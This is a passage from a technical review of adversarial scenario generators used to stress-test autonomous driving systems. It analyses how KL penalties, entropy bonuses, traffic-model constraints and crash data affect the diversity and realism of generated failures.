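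When the reference is the nominal distribution p(x) and every failure earns a reward of 1, failures appear in exactly the proportions of the failure distribution p*(x), and β only determines how many runs fail. The simulated lunar lander fails once in 1.8 million random runs, so a β of about 0.07 would make half of the generator's runs fail.

Adaptive stress testing can reach the same distribution with a plain entropy bonus over whole scenarios. Its reward for a failing run is log p(x) plus a constant. The optimum weights each scenario by the exponential of its reward divided by the temperature, so at a temperature of exactly 1 the distribution among failures is again p*(x). Lower temperatures exaggerate differences in likelihood. If one failure is 10 percent more likely than another, it has 52 percent of their combined probability at a temperature of 1 and 72 percent at 0.1.

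### Small reward gaps and biased references

GX-Chen and colleagues asked whether the optimum itself is diverse, supposing that training finds it perfectly. They compare two outputs x and y:

log [q(x)/q(y)] = log [p₀(x)/p₀(y)] + [R(x) − R(y)] / β

If the reference gives two outputs the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. For a reward gap of 0.1 and a regularization weight β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better output is about 10⁴³ times as likely, so the optimal policy almost never produces the other. A plain entropy bonus with the same weight has the same problem.

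If the rewards are equal, the second term disappears and the reference ratio remains, whatever the value of β. Lowering the penalty will therefore produce more failures, but it won't correct a biased reference by making the rare failures more common relative to the others.

When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, exactly one value of β can make them equally likely, provided the output with the higher reward has the lower reference probability. That value is the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, which gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The preferred output changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. With many failure modes, a single β will not usually make them all equally likely.

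GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, so they consider keeping the reference ratio a defect. But if a tester needs realistic frequencies and the reference is accurate, the generator should keep that ratio. Doing so becomes a problem when the reference has learned too little about rare behaviour, or when the goal is to see each failure mode at least once.

### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

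For a generator q and a target distribution g, *reverse KL* is D(q‖g) and *forward KL* is D(g‖q). Only forward KL heavily penalises a generator for missing a mode, so textbooks call it mass-covering and call reverse KL mode-seeking.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this rule depends on the generator. When they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, the curve settled on one peak under reverse KL and stretched over both under forward KL. A flexible generator, with a separate probability for every output, matched both peaks under either divergence. Both divergences are zero when q = g, so they have the same optimum if the generator can represent it.

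It does matter when forward KL serves as a penalty for leaving the reference. The objective is then Σ q(x) R(x) − β · D(p₀‖q), and its optimum is

q(x) = β p₀(x) / (Λ − R(x))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Failures with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. With unequal rewards, the result can be less diverse than with reverse KL. In the example with four failures and a uniform reference, if engineers choose β so that 97 percent of runs fail, the best failure makes up more than 99.9 percent of all failures. The effective number is 1.0, compared with 2.4 under the entropy bonus. The penalty only prevents probabilities from getting too close to zero. Once every scenario has a tiny share, the rest goes to the one with the highest reward.

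Li and colleagues nevertheless blame reverse KL for mode collapse and propose forward KL as the cure. Their forward KL is the divergence D(g‖q) from the reward-based target g, not a penalty for leaving the reference. Minimising it directly would require samples from g, which they consider infeasible for large problems, since there are already around 10¹⁸ possible routes through 20 cities. Their method instead draws a group of outputs from the generator, calculates the share each should have within the group, and penalises the squared difference between that share and the actual one.

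On a set of optimisation puzzles, this method raised average solution quality from GRPO's 40.1 percent to 43.9 percent. The score measures the quality of solutions, not their variety, so it is only indirect evidence of diversity. Because the group consists of the generator's own outputs, the method can preserve a failure mode but has no direct way to recover one that the generator no longer produces.

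Sampling from the starting model avoids that limitation. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026) reports that a penalty computed from such samples improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one success in several attempts, on mathematics and database queries. This is compatible with the formulas above. Repeatedly sampling from a broad reference can keep a generator broad, but it does not make the reference's rare outputs more common.

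### Correcting the reward for improbable scenarios

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that makes the optimum treat all good outputs alike. They call it *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). For each batch of outputs, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ. Outputs with a reward of at least τ count as good.
2. Among the good outputs, choose the one with the highest reference probability as the *anchor* z.
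3. Replace the reward of each good output y with R(z) + β · [log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)].
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

When we put the new reward into the optimum, p₀(y) cancels. Every good output then has the same weight, p₀(z) exp(R(z)/β).

For example, suppose three failing scenarios have reference probabilities in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, all with a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. MARA changes their rewards to 1.00, 1.07 and 1.18. Dividing these small increases by β and exponentiating gives factors of 2 and 6, which exactly cancel the bias of the reference.

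The method also removes gaps in reward. In the example with four failures, all of them count as good at a threshold of 0.5. With the best failure as the anchor and a β of 0.1, 99 percent of runs fail and the effective number is 4.0. But the result depends on the anchor. If the failure with reward 0.5 had a slightly higher reference probability than the others, all four would receive its reward, and only about 37 percent of runs would fail.

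GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a language model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the one the starting model preferred. Many of the MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. With equal rewards, the optimum would preserve the starting ratio of the two answers, yet the ordinary runs collapsed, and a few settled on the less likely answer, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

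Results on harder tasks were more mixed. In creative writing, the forward-KL version produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model, but a measure of difference in meaning did not improve. In a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. The number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59, but this drop was within the variation between runs.

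In scenario generation, MARA would equalise the probability of individual scenarios rather than failure modes, so a mode with 5,000 slightly different paths would still appear 50 times as often as one with 100. It also gives a larger bonus to scenarios that are less probable under the reference model. If that model describes real traffic, a barely plausible collision would be generated as often as an ordinary one, and engineers would need a separate limit on plausibility.

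### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose for the feedback loop, replaces the reward rᵢ with rᵢ/pᵢ and treats pᵢ as a fixed number when computing the update. Under softmax, each score then changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ rₖ

This rate is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ, so the generator settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. Minimising the forward KL divergence from that distribution gives the same update, so the method achieves in a simple setting what Li and colleagues approximate with groups.

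For the four failures in the example, the shares would be 31, 28, 25 and 16 percent, with 3.9 effective kinds and no harmless runs. No temperature in the table does as well, but the result depends on harmless runs earning exactly zero. If each of the 1,000 harmless scenarios earned 0.01 for a near miss, their rewards would total 10, against 3.2 for the failures, and only 24 percent of runs would fail.

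Sinha and colleagues estimate pᵢ by counting outcomes in a batch. Suppose a batch of 16 runs contains eight van failures and one low-sun failure, each worth 1 point before dividing by pᵢ. The van failures have a frequency of 0.5, so they receive 2 points each, or 16 in total. The low-sun failure has a frequency of 1/16, so it receives 16 points. To avoid extreme values, the algorithm never divides by less than a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, the low-sun failure would receive 5 points.

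The method needs a label for each outcome, but a tester often has no list of failure modes. If every trajectory counts as a separate outcome, each will usually appear once per batch. All the rewards then grow by the same factor, so the correction has no effect. The correction also does nothing for failures missing from the batch.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a *hyper-grid*, a grid with two or four dimensions. The program starts in one corner. At each turn, it either increases one coordinate by a step or stops and collects the reward of its cell. Most cells have a reward of 0.1. Small regions near the corners have the highest reward, and larger areas have a reward in between. The two-dimensional grid has four of these small regions, and the four-dimensional grid has 16.

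One experiment compared GRPO, FlowRL, which trains towards a reward-based distribution, and GRPO with inverse probability scaling, all with an entropy bonus. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one of the four best regions, while the scaled version covered all four. Its reported distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two. In four dimensions its advantage was much smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 compared with 0.00052. The methods used the same optimisation settings, so the experiment compares their objectives and does not show how a stronger entropy bonus would have performed.

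### Can entropy prevent collapse?

Sinha and colleagues write that collapse is inevitable "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm". For a different objective, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that an entropy or KL term "prevents mode collapse", because the optimum is unique and gives every action some probability.

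The theorem behind the feedback loop applies to expected reward alone. An entropy bonus changes the objective and adds a term to the equation. For a softmax generator, the log-ratio of two outcomes now changes at the rate

pᵢ [aᵢ − T(log pᵢ + H)] − pⱼ [aⱼ − T(log pⱼ + H)]

We can apply this to the street crossing, again treating harmless runs as one outcome. Late in training, 1 percent of runs were harmless and there were 12 van failures for every low-sun failure. Without a bonus, the log-ratio of van to low-sun failures rises at a rate of 0.008. A bonus with a temperature of 0.01 slows the rise to 0.005. At a temperature of 0.1, the log-ratio falls at a rate of 0.030, so low-sun failures start to become more common relative to van failures.

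The bonus does not help at every stage. At the start, when 90 percent of runs are harmless, a temperature of 0.1 slightly increases the drift towards van failures, from 0.018 to 0.021. The bonus raises the probability of both failures because both are rare, but the more common one rises faster. The later recovery also assumes exact updates, so it does not apply to a real generator that has stopped sampling low-sun failures.

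An entropy bonus can therefore prevent complete collapse in principle, but giving every failure some probability is a weak guarantee. At a temperature of 0.05, the weakest failure in the earlier example appears once in 25,400 runs. Later in their paper, Sinha and colleagues more cautiously write that entropy and KL terms oppose collapse without eliminating it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why collapse is hard to reverse. It proves that, in an idealised model without an entropy bonus, the expected learning signal for a solution approaches zero as the solution becomes rare.

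### Random steering and different crashes

The derivation above concerns entropy over whole scenarios, but most algorithms reward randomness in individual actions. Soft actor-critic, a widely used training method, adds the entropy of the generator's choices in each situation to the reward, as *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. For an adversarial car, this bonus rewards randomness in steering and acceleration at each moment.

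If each scenario leads to one outcome, we can split the entropy of the scenarios into two parts:

H(scenarios) = H(outcomes) + H(scenarios within each outcome)

A generator can get the entire entropy bonus by varying scenarios that all end in the same failure. Suppose a car that is about to cut in front of the system under test makes 20 small, independent steering choices, each slightly left or slightly right with equal probability. It can produce 2²⁰ (about a million) different scenarios, with an entropy of 20 bits. If they all end in the same rear-end collision, the entropy of the outcomes is zero.

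An entropy bonus over scenarios also favours outcomes that the generator can reach in many ways. When outcomes are equally rewarded, the optimal generator produces each one in proportion to the number of scenarios that lead to it, whatever the temperature. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, so the optimal split was 5 to 1. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early on, but by the end almost 100 percent of its runs went to the first. The path counts explain only some of this imbalance, so the rest must come from the training process. Inverse probability scaling kept the destinations at similar frequencies but still used only a few of the paths to each.

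Path counting may also have affected the hyper-grid test. On a two-dimensional grid with eight cells per side, the best cells are (1,1), (1,6), (6,1) and (6,6), counting from zero. They can be reached by 2, 7, 7 and 924 paths, respectively. Even if a generator were perfectly trained with a bonus for entropy over paths, 98 percent of its visits to these four cells would be to (6,6). A single dominant region is therefore weak evidence that the entropy bonus failed, because the bonus may have rewarded variety in paths rather than in the cells they reach.

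Some generators choose among several bell curves, and engineers can reward entropy over that choice. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mixture of eight curves and adds a term that pushes them apart. Without such a term, the choice could have maximum entropy even if all eight curves lay in the same place. Even with the term, different curves can lead to the same crash.

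Entropy over outcomes is closest to what testers want, but it requires defining the outcomes. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating collisions, groups crashes by whether contact was at the front, rear or side of the tested car, so its entropy score can miss differences in cause. Similarly, in language models, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that an entropy bonus on individual words did not restore a variety of attack strategies and lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points.

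### Evidence from driving simulations

Hardly any driving studies vary only the entropy weight and count the resulting kinds of crash, so the field has no reliable estimate of how much diversity the bonus restores. Researchers often include it for another purpose. *ARC* (2021) trained a lead car to cause collisions with the car behind it and used an entropy term to encourage it to explore different accelerations. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) notes that such bonuses help exploration but do not target specific weaknesses of the driving system.

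The nearest driving experiment changed the temperature at which a trained model generates its output. This rescales the finished model's probabilities and does not alter its training objective. *ROMAN* (2026), which generates scenarios for testing driving systems, reports these results for an increase from 0.25 to 1.25:

| Measure | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (validity) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
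| Satisfaction (validity) | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Distinct-1 (variety of words, higher is better) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-BLEU (overlap between outputs, lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.30 |

As in the worked example, variety rose as validity fell. But the two diversity scores compare the text of the generated scenarios, and two differently worded scenarios can produce the same crash. A separate training setting also mattered. With the best combination, completeness was 0.91 and satisfaction 0.90 at a generation temperature of 1.00, so choosing that setting well avoided most of the loss in validity.

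Language models trained on reasoning problems provide a cleaner test of the entropy weight. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs with weights of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Entropy eventually rose sharply and training broke down in every run, sooner with larger weights. In another comparison, with a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on another. The developers then adjusted the weight during training to keep entropy above a target. A weight that works for one driving system may also fail for another, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

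Driving researchers have produced varied crashes more reliably by changing something other than the entropy weight. *RiskStage* (2026) chose better starting positions on 50 recorded traffic scenes, which raised the entropy over interaction types from 2.02 to 2.26 and the share of valid outputs from 52.7 to 69.3 percent.

Separate training runs can also add diversity. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), one lead car repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the car behind was close and accelerating hard, then braked. Another slowed both cars to a low speed, accelerated away, and braked when the follower tried to catch up.

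*AED* (2025) used language models to write a different reward for each training run, aimed at collisions on the left, on the right or at the rear. In highway and roundabout simulations, it found all three types, or came close, within three runs. The baseline used the same handcrafted reward in every run and found fewer types.

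## How do generators keep scenarios realistic, and what does that cost in diversity?

The reference model in a KL penalty is usually a *traffic model*, a neural network that has learned from recorded drives how vehicles and pedestrians tend to move. Engineers can keep a generator close to this model with a soft penalty or a hard constraint. A *soft penalty* reduces the reward for unusual behaviour, so the generator can still choose that behaviour if the reward it earns outweighs the penalty. A *hard constraint* rules out everything beyond a fixed limit, whatever the reward. Recent systems use either or both, and their developers have published far more figures on collisions and realism than on diversity.

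### A penalty for leaving the traffic model

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a program that trains a car's driving policy and an attacker against each other. The attacker controls one other vehicle near the car. It tries to lower the car's *return* J, the total reward for making progress and driving safely, while staying close to a traffic model p₀:

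maximise −E[J] − τ · D(q‖p₀)

Here q is the attacker's distribution over trajectories and τ is the weight of the penalty. This is the previous section's KL-penalised objective with reward −J, so the ideal attacker multiplies each trajectory's ordinary probability by exp(−J/τ) and rescales. Because J covers the whole drive, the attacker also gains from failures other than crashes, such as making the car stall at an intersection.

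Nobody can sample from the ideal distribution directly, so each round of training approximates it:

1. Starting from a recorded traffic scene, the attacker proposes 32 trajectories for its vehicle.
2. A quick geometric calculation compares each proposal with up to five of the car's recent drives in the same scene and estimates the car's return.
3. The program pairs up proposals that lie well apart on the road and have clearly different estimated returns.
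4. Training makes the more harmful proposal in each pair more likely relative to the other, using the frozen traffic model as the baseline.
5. The car practises against one proposal, which the program draws at random with a preference for harmful ones.

The experiments ran in the MetaDrive simulator on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives. Against a car trained by reinforcement learning, ADV-0 caused a collision in 40.7 percent of scenes. SEAL and CAT, two earlier generators that also choose among a traffic model's proposals, caused collisions in 37.6 and 36.8 percent. A simple heuristic attacker reached 69.6 percent, so the paper's statement that ADV-0 "consistently outperforms competing baselines" is true only of the other baselines.

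Selection accounts for most of ADV-0's effect. When the attacker followed the traffic model's scores, the car collided in 12.5 percent of scenes. Picking the most harmful of the 32 proposals instead raised this to 36.3 percent. Adversarial training of the attacker then added the last 4.4 points.

That training also made the attacker's trajectories less likely under the traffic model, although a separate penalty for implausible motion stayed similar. The closest figure to a measure of diversity is the share of scenarios that fall into rare clusters of trajectories, which rose from 14 to 25 percent. But this measures rarity, so a generator that repeated a single rare manoeuvre would score 100 percent. The collision tests also used only the most harmful proposal for each scene, so they leave out any variety that random selection adds during training.

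The paper proves that the car's return in real traffic is at least its return against the attacker minus a term that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. It reports a divergence of 0.27 after two million training steps. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives future rewards less weight than most driving studies do, the subtracted term would be more than six times the largest possible return. The bound is a reason a designer might want a small divergence, but it offers no practical assurance of safety.

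### A short list of permitted movements

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, use hard limits instead. Their traffic model works like a language model, except that it predicts movements instead of words. Each *motion token* combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, which gives 3,969 possible tokens. At each step, the program chooses a token for the attacking vehicle:

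1. The traffic model assigns a probability to every token.
2. The program keeps the 20 most probable tokens and discards the rest.
3. A second network estimates, for each remaining token, whether the tested car could still avoid a collision.
4. Among the tokens that leave the car a way out, the program takes the one that brings the attacker closest to it. If no token does, it takes the one that the network rates as least bad.

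The second network estimates the *largest feasible region*, the set of situations from which some driver could still escape. Its definition uses a violation score h, which is −1 while the two vehicles are further apart than a safety distance and 16 once they are closer:

V(s) = min over driving policies of [max over future times of h]

If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving keeps the car clear of the attacker throughout. Calculating V(s) exactly would require considering every possible driving policy, so Cui and colleagues use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from stored records without running new trials. They collected 300,000 simulated interactions and gave extra weight to those that turned out well, to approximate the best possible driver.

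They tested the method in the Waymax simulator on 1,000 Waymo scenes and 1,000 from nuPlan, another collection of recorded drives. For the collision rate, the tested car repeated its recorded drive without reacting. A planner that does react then drove the same scenarios, which gave the share that it could solve. For realism, they compared the attacker's speeds with recorded ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. These are the results on the Waymo scenes:

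| Method | Collisions | Solved by the planner | Speed divergence (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 |

On nuPlan, SaFeR caused collisions in 75.7 percent of scenes, and the planner solved 80.1 percent.

The collision column reports results for a car that never brakes for other road users. When the planner drove the car instead, it solved 86.5 percent of SaFeR's Waymo scenarios, so at most 13.5 percent exposed a weakness in that planner. The same planner also drove the car in a third of the interactions used to train the feasibility network, so the network may have favoured scenarios that this planner can solve.

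Cui and colleagues report no diversity figure, and their design allows little variety. The program always picks the same token in a given situation, so the attacker's choice has zero entropy. Crashes can vary only through the starting scene and the other road users.

Keeping only the top 20 tokens does not guarantee a realistic choice, despite the paper's claim, because the rule limits a token's rank and not its probability. On an empty straight road, the twentieth token might have a probability of one in a million, and the rule would still allow it. At a busy junction, the rule might exclude a token with a probability of 2 percent because it ranks twenty-first.

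The limit also applies to each step separately. Suppose the attacker makes 16 choices over eight seconds and always takes a token whose probability is 2 percent, while an ordinary driver takes tokens whose probability is about 20 percent. Each movement is believable, but the whole trajectory is about 10¹⁶ times less likely than the ordinary one. ADV-0's penalty applies to whole trajectories, so it would include this difference.

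### Crashes that the car could have avoided

A third approach restricts the situation that the attacker creates instead of the attacker's style of driving. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, look for scenarios that are physically solvable but still defeat the tested car. They describe each moment with two numbers. The *risk* φ is an estimate of how close the car is to a collision, and it comes from a small network that learns during the search. The *feasibility* σ comes from formulas for stopping distances, with an allowance for swerving. It is negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent the crash. The generator then solves

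maximise J_φ subject to J_σ ≥ ε

where J_φ and J_σ are totals of the two numbers over a run, with later moments counting for less, and ε is the required safety margin.

The stopping-distance formulas adapt Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules that Corso and colleagues used to judge fault. Ruan and colleagues found the original distances too cautious because they would exclude many near-crashes that a car can still avoid, so they removed the reaction time and assumed that everyone brakes as hard as possible.

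An average over a whole run can hide a few impossible moments among many harmless ones, so the training program checks each time step. If σ is below ε now or at the next step, the update focuses on restoring feasibility, and otherwise on raising the risk. The constraint is softer in practice than in the formula because this check changes what the generator learns but does not block its actions, so a trained generator can still create an unavoidable crash.

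During training, ε moves through eight levels between 0 and 0.35 so that the generator explores different margins. Collisions became less common as the margin widened. In the scenarios for which Ruan and colleagues give figures, 37.6 percent of runs ended in a collision when ε was between 0 and 0.1, 10.7 percent when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and none when it was 0.35.

Ruan and colleagues compared ScenePilot with seven other generators on SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations with ten routes each in the CARLA simulator. ScenePilot's scenarios caused collisions in 89.3 percent of runs. The other generators ranged from 58.4 percent to 83.1 percent, with ChatScene the highest. For each route, Ruan and colleagues trained ScenePilot for 3,000 episodes and kept the ten most dangerous runs, so the 89.3 percent applies only to those selected runs.

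The tested cars were also simple. Their controllers received four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the speed, the rate of turning, and whether a vehicle was in front. On unprotected left turns, more capable driving systems did much better. CARLA's autopilot collided in 11 percent of ScenePilot's scenarios, and TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, collided in 16 percent. In scenarios from KING, an earlier generator, the rates were 9 and 4 percent, respectively.

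ScenePilot is the only one of these systems with a score intended to measure coverage. Ruan and colleagues plot every solvable moment from the failing runs by its risk and feasibility, divide the plot into 1,600 squares, and calculate the share of squares that contain at least one moment. In the red-light scenario, the generator covered 20.9 percent of the squares when it used both the risk limit and the physical limit, 9.6 percent with only the risk limit, and 8.4 percent with only the physical limit. For right turns, the figures were 35.1, 18.3 and 13.3 percent.

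This is evidence that the combination reaches a wider range of danger levels than either part alone. It is only weak evidence that the combination finds more kinds of failure, because a single type of rear-end crash passes through many squares as the gap closes. The comparison covers two traffic situations and includes no rival generator. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that, with fixed routes, most of the variety is in the few seconds around the conflict.

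The physical limit depends on assumptions too. ScenePilot assumes that the tested car can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, it would need 32 metres to stop, compared with 12 metres at 8 metres per second squared. If a vehicle blocks the lane 20 metres ahead, the formula classifies the crash as unavoidable by braking, although a car with good brakes and half a second of delay could just stop in time. The search therefore avoids some failures attributable to the tested car. The constraint also isn't based on recorded human behaviour, so a vehicle may swerve in a way no driver would, provided the tested car can still avoid a crash.

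### Guiding the traffic model as it samples

The three approaches so far search for danger either in training the attacker or in its choice among the traffic model's proposals. Another approach is to leave the traffic model unchanged and adjust its output. This is common with *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a trajectory through many small corrections. At each correction, a guidance term can push the trajectory towards a collision. Over a long simulation, errors can build up and make vehicles jerk or leave the road.

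Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, replace the diffusion model with a *flow model*, which goes from noise to a finished sequence of accelerations and turning rates in one step. The guidance comes afterwards:

1. The program ranks vehicles by how soon they might collide and selects the most critical ones to control.
2. The flow model produces 5.2 seconds of movement for each vehicle.
3. An optimiser adjusts the movements of the selected vehicles 30 times. It reduces their distance to the nearest other vehicle and penalises driving off the road, with weights of 50 and 1.
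4. The simulator executes the first half second, and the program plans again.

The optimiser starts from the traffic model's output and takes a limited number of small steps, which keeps the result near the model without an explicit penalty for leaving it. The strength of this soft restriction depends on the step size and the number of steps.

The experiments used 100 scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Li and colleagues convert the collision rate into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest rate in any of their experiments, and combine four other measures into a realism score. STRIVE, an earlier method, caused the most collisions whatever the number of controlled vehicles:

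| Controlled vehicles | STRIVE: collisions / realism | RiskFlow: collisions / realism |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.86 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.00 / 0.14 | 0.32 / 0.58 |

The raw collision rates give no sign that guidance causes collisions. The flow model produced collisions in 44 to 51 percent of scenes without any guidance, depending on the number of controlled vehicles, and in 39 to 46 percent with full guidance. The rate was lower with full guidance in all five comparisons, but the differences were 3 to 10 scenes out of 100 with one random seed, so they do not establish that guidance prevents collisions.

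Human drivers rarely collide in ordinary recorded traffic. If an unguided model that imitates them crashes in almost half of the scenes, many of those crashes must come from errors in the model, so a high collision rate is weak evidence of a successful attack. The off-road penalty had a clearer effect. With five controlled vehicles, full guidance reduced the share of off-road positions from 2.03 to 0.89 percent.

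None of RiskFlow's five metrics measures diversity, and the realism score discourages it because two of its four measures are distances from the recorded drive. If a driver waited at a junction in the recording, a generated driver who pulls out gets a worse realism score, even if half of all drivers would have pulled out.

### What the traffic model leaves out

A traffic model can assign high probability only to behaviour that its training data contain. At the street crossing, a tenth of the car's failures involve a pedestrian who turns back halfway. Suppose the training data include almost nobody who turns back, so the model gives that failure a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The hard limit in this example removes any failure that the model rates below 1 in 100 million, so it removes this one, even though every failure earns the same reward.

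| Failure | Real frequency per million passes | Traffic model, per million passes | Real share | Share under a KL penalty | Share under a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the van | 6 | 6 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Low sun | 3 | 3 | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Turns back | 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.001% | 0% |

Under the penalty, about one failure in 90,000 involves a pedestrian who turns back. A team that generates 10,000 failures has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing at least one of these. The suite would look believable, with no sign that a tenth of the real failures were missing. A weaker penalty would not help, because the rewards are equal.

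Under the soft penalty, the turning-back failure becomes as common as the van failure if its reward is 11β higher, where β is the weight of the penalty (1.1 points when β is 0.1). But the traffic model may give the same tiny probability to a pedestrian who chases the car as it swerves. Any reward large enough to make the generator produce the first behaviour will also make it produce the second if the crash is equally severe, so the penalty can't distinguish behaviour that is rare in the data from behaviour that does not exist.

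The hard limit keeps absurd pedestrian behavior out of the test suite, but it also excludes a real failure mode, and no reward can bring either back. SaFeR likewise excludes any movement that ranks below the top 20, regardless of reward.

A soft penalty can also act as a hard limit, because a generator has to sample a behaviour before it can be rewarded for it. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians who are halfway across turn back, but the traffic model assigns this a probability of 0.01 percent. A generator that draws 32 proposals per attempt, as ADV-0 does, would include at least one such path in 27.5 percent of attempts at the true rate, but in 0.3 percent at the model's rate. Training can gradually shift the proposals towards less likely paths, but only by building on paths the generator has already drawn.

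*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges this limit. Its guarantee assumes that real traffic stays within what is plausible under the traffic model, which the paper defends as a necessary assumption for data-based simulation. The assumption is weakest for rare behaviour, on which the model has the least data.

Hard limits are therefore better suited to physics than to behaviour. No pedestrian accelerates to 40 km/h in one stride, so a correctly set limit on acceleration excludes no real behaviour. But people do turn back in the middle of the road, and a limit learned from too little data will exclude some of these cases. A soft penalty keeps them possible, although someone then has to inspect the unlikely scenarios and separate plausible behaviour from artefacts.

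### Borrowing from real crashes

Another way to fill the gap is to add data about behaviour that ordinary recordings lack. For *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents and used computer vision tools to estimate each road user's path. They then removed videos with poor tracking, too little footage before the accident or unavoidable collisions, which left about 144 crash scenarios with the trajectories of 385 people or vehicles involved. They labelled each manoeuvre as safe, neutral or unsafe according to whether it had made the situation better or worse.

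RCG uses these records to judge how closely a proposed trajectory resembles real dangerous driving:

1. A network learns to represent trajectories from large collections of everyday drives, placing similar behaviour close together and keeping safe, neutral and unsafe behaviour apart.
2. Further training on the crash trajectories adjusts this representation.
3. A scenario generator proposes several paths for the attacking vehicle.
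4. The program selects the path that most resembles real unsafe behaviour in that situation.

Stoler and colleagues considered the hand-written scores in CAT and SEAL too aggressive and replaced them with this selection rule. Cars trained against the new scenarios improved their driving success by an average of 9.2 percent across seven evaluation settings. This improvement shows that the scenarios are useful for training, but it is only indirect evidence that they are realistic and doesn't establish how varied they are.

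RCG uses crash records to correct how it chooses among proposals, but the proposals still come from a model of ordinary traffic. If that model never generates a pedestrian who turns back, RCG cannot select one.

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses crash data to change the traffic model's predictions. Its system, CRAG, describes a pair of vehicles with seven numbers for their relative position, heading and speeds. CRAG trains a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct examples, on these descriptions. The training data comes only from crashes, because ordinary driving would otherwise far outnumber the few dangerous examples.

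During a simulation, CRAG checks for signs of risk. If it finds none, the ordinary traffic model controls the surrounding vehicles. If it finds a risk, it searches for a small change to that model's parameters that moves the predicted situation towards a chosen type of crash in the compressed space. A surrounding vehicle can then drift from normal into dangerous driving mid-run, much as people do, and the run ends at a collision. Changing the parameters also lets CRAG produce behaviour that was very unlikely under the original model. Lu and colleagues report that CRAG produces more diverse scenarios than existing baselines.

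Crash records also have gaps. Even if RCG's 144 crashes were a random sample, a failure mode that causes 1 percent of crashes would have a 23.5 percent chance of being absent. The records also describe how human drivers crash. An automated car may fail when other road users behave normally, as in the low-sun case at the crossing, and an attacker that imitates the behaviour behind human crashes would rarely produce such a test.

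### Do these methods resolve the trade-off?

Cui and colleagues write that SaFeR "effectively resolves the fundamental trade-off" between danger, feasibility and realism. If that were so, its users would no longer have to choose between them. But the results change considerably with the number of tokens that the program keeps:

| Tokens kept | Collisions | Solved by the planner | Speed divergence |
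|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 20 almost quadruples the collision rate with little loss of realism, so 20 is a sensible setting for SaFeR. Going from 20 to 100 adds 4.4 percentage points to the collision rate but more than triples the divergence from recorded speeds. The feasibility limit also reduces collisions. Without it, the collision rate rose to 82.7 percent, but the planner could solve only 52.7 percent of the scenarios.

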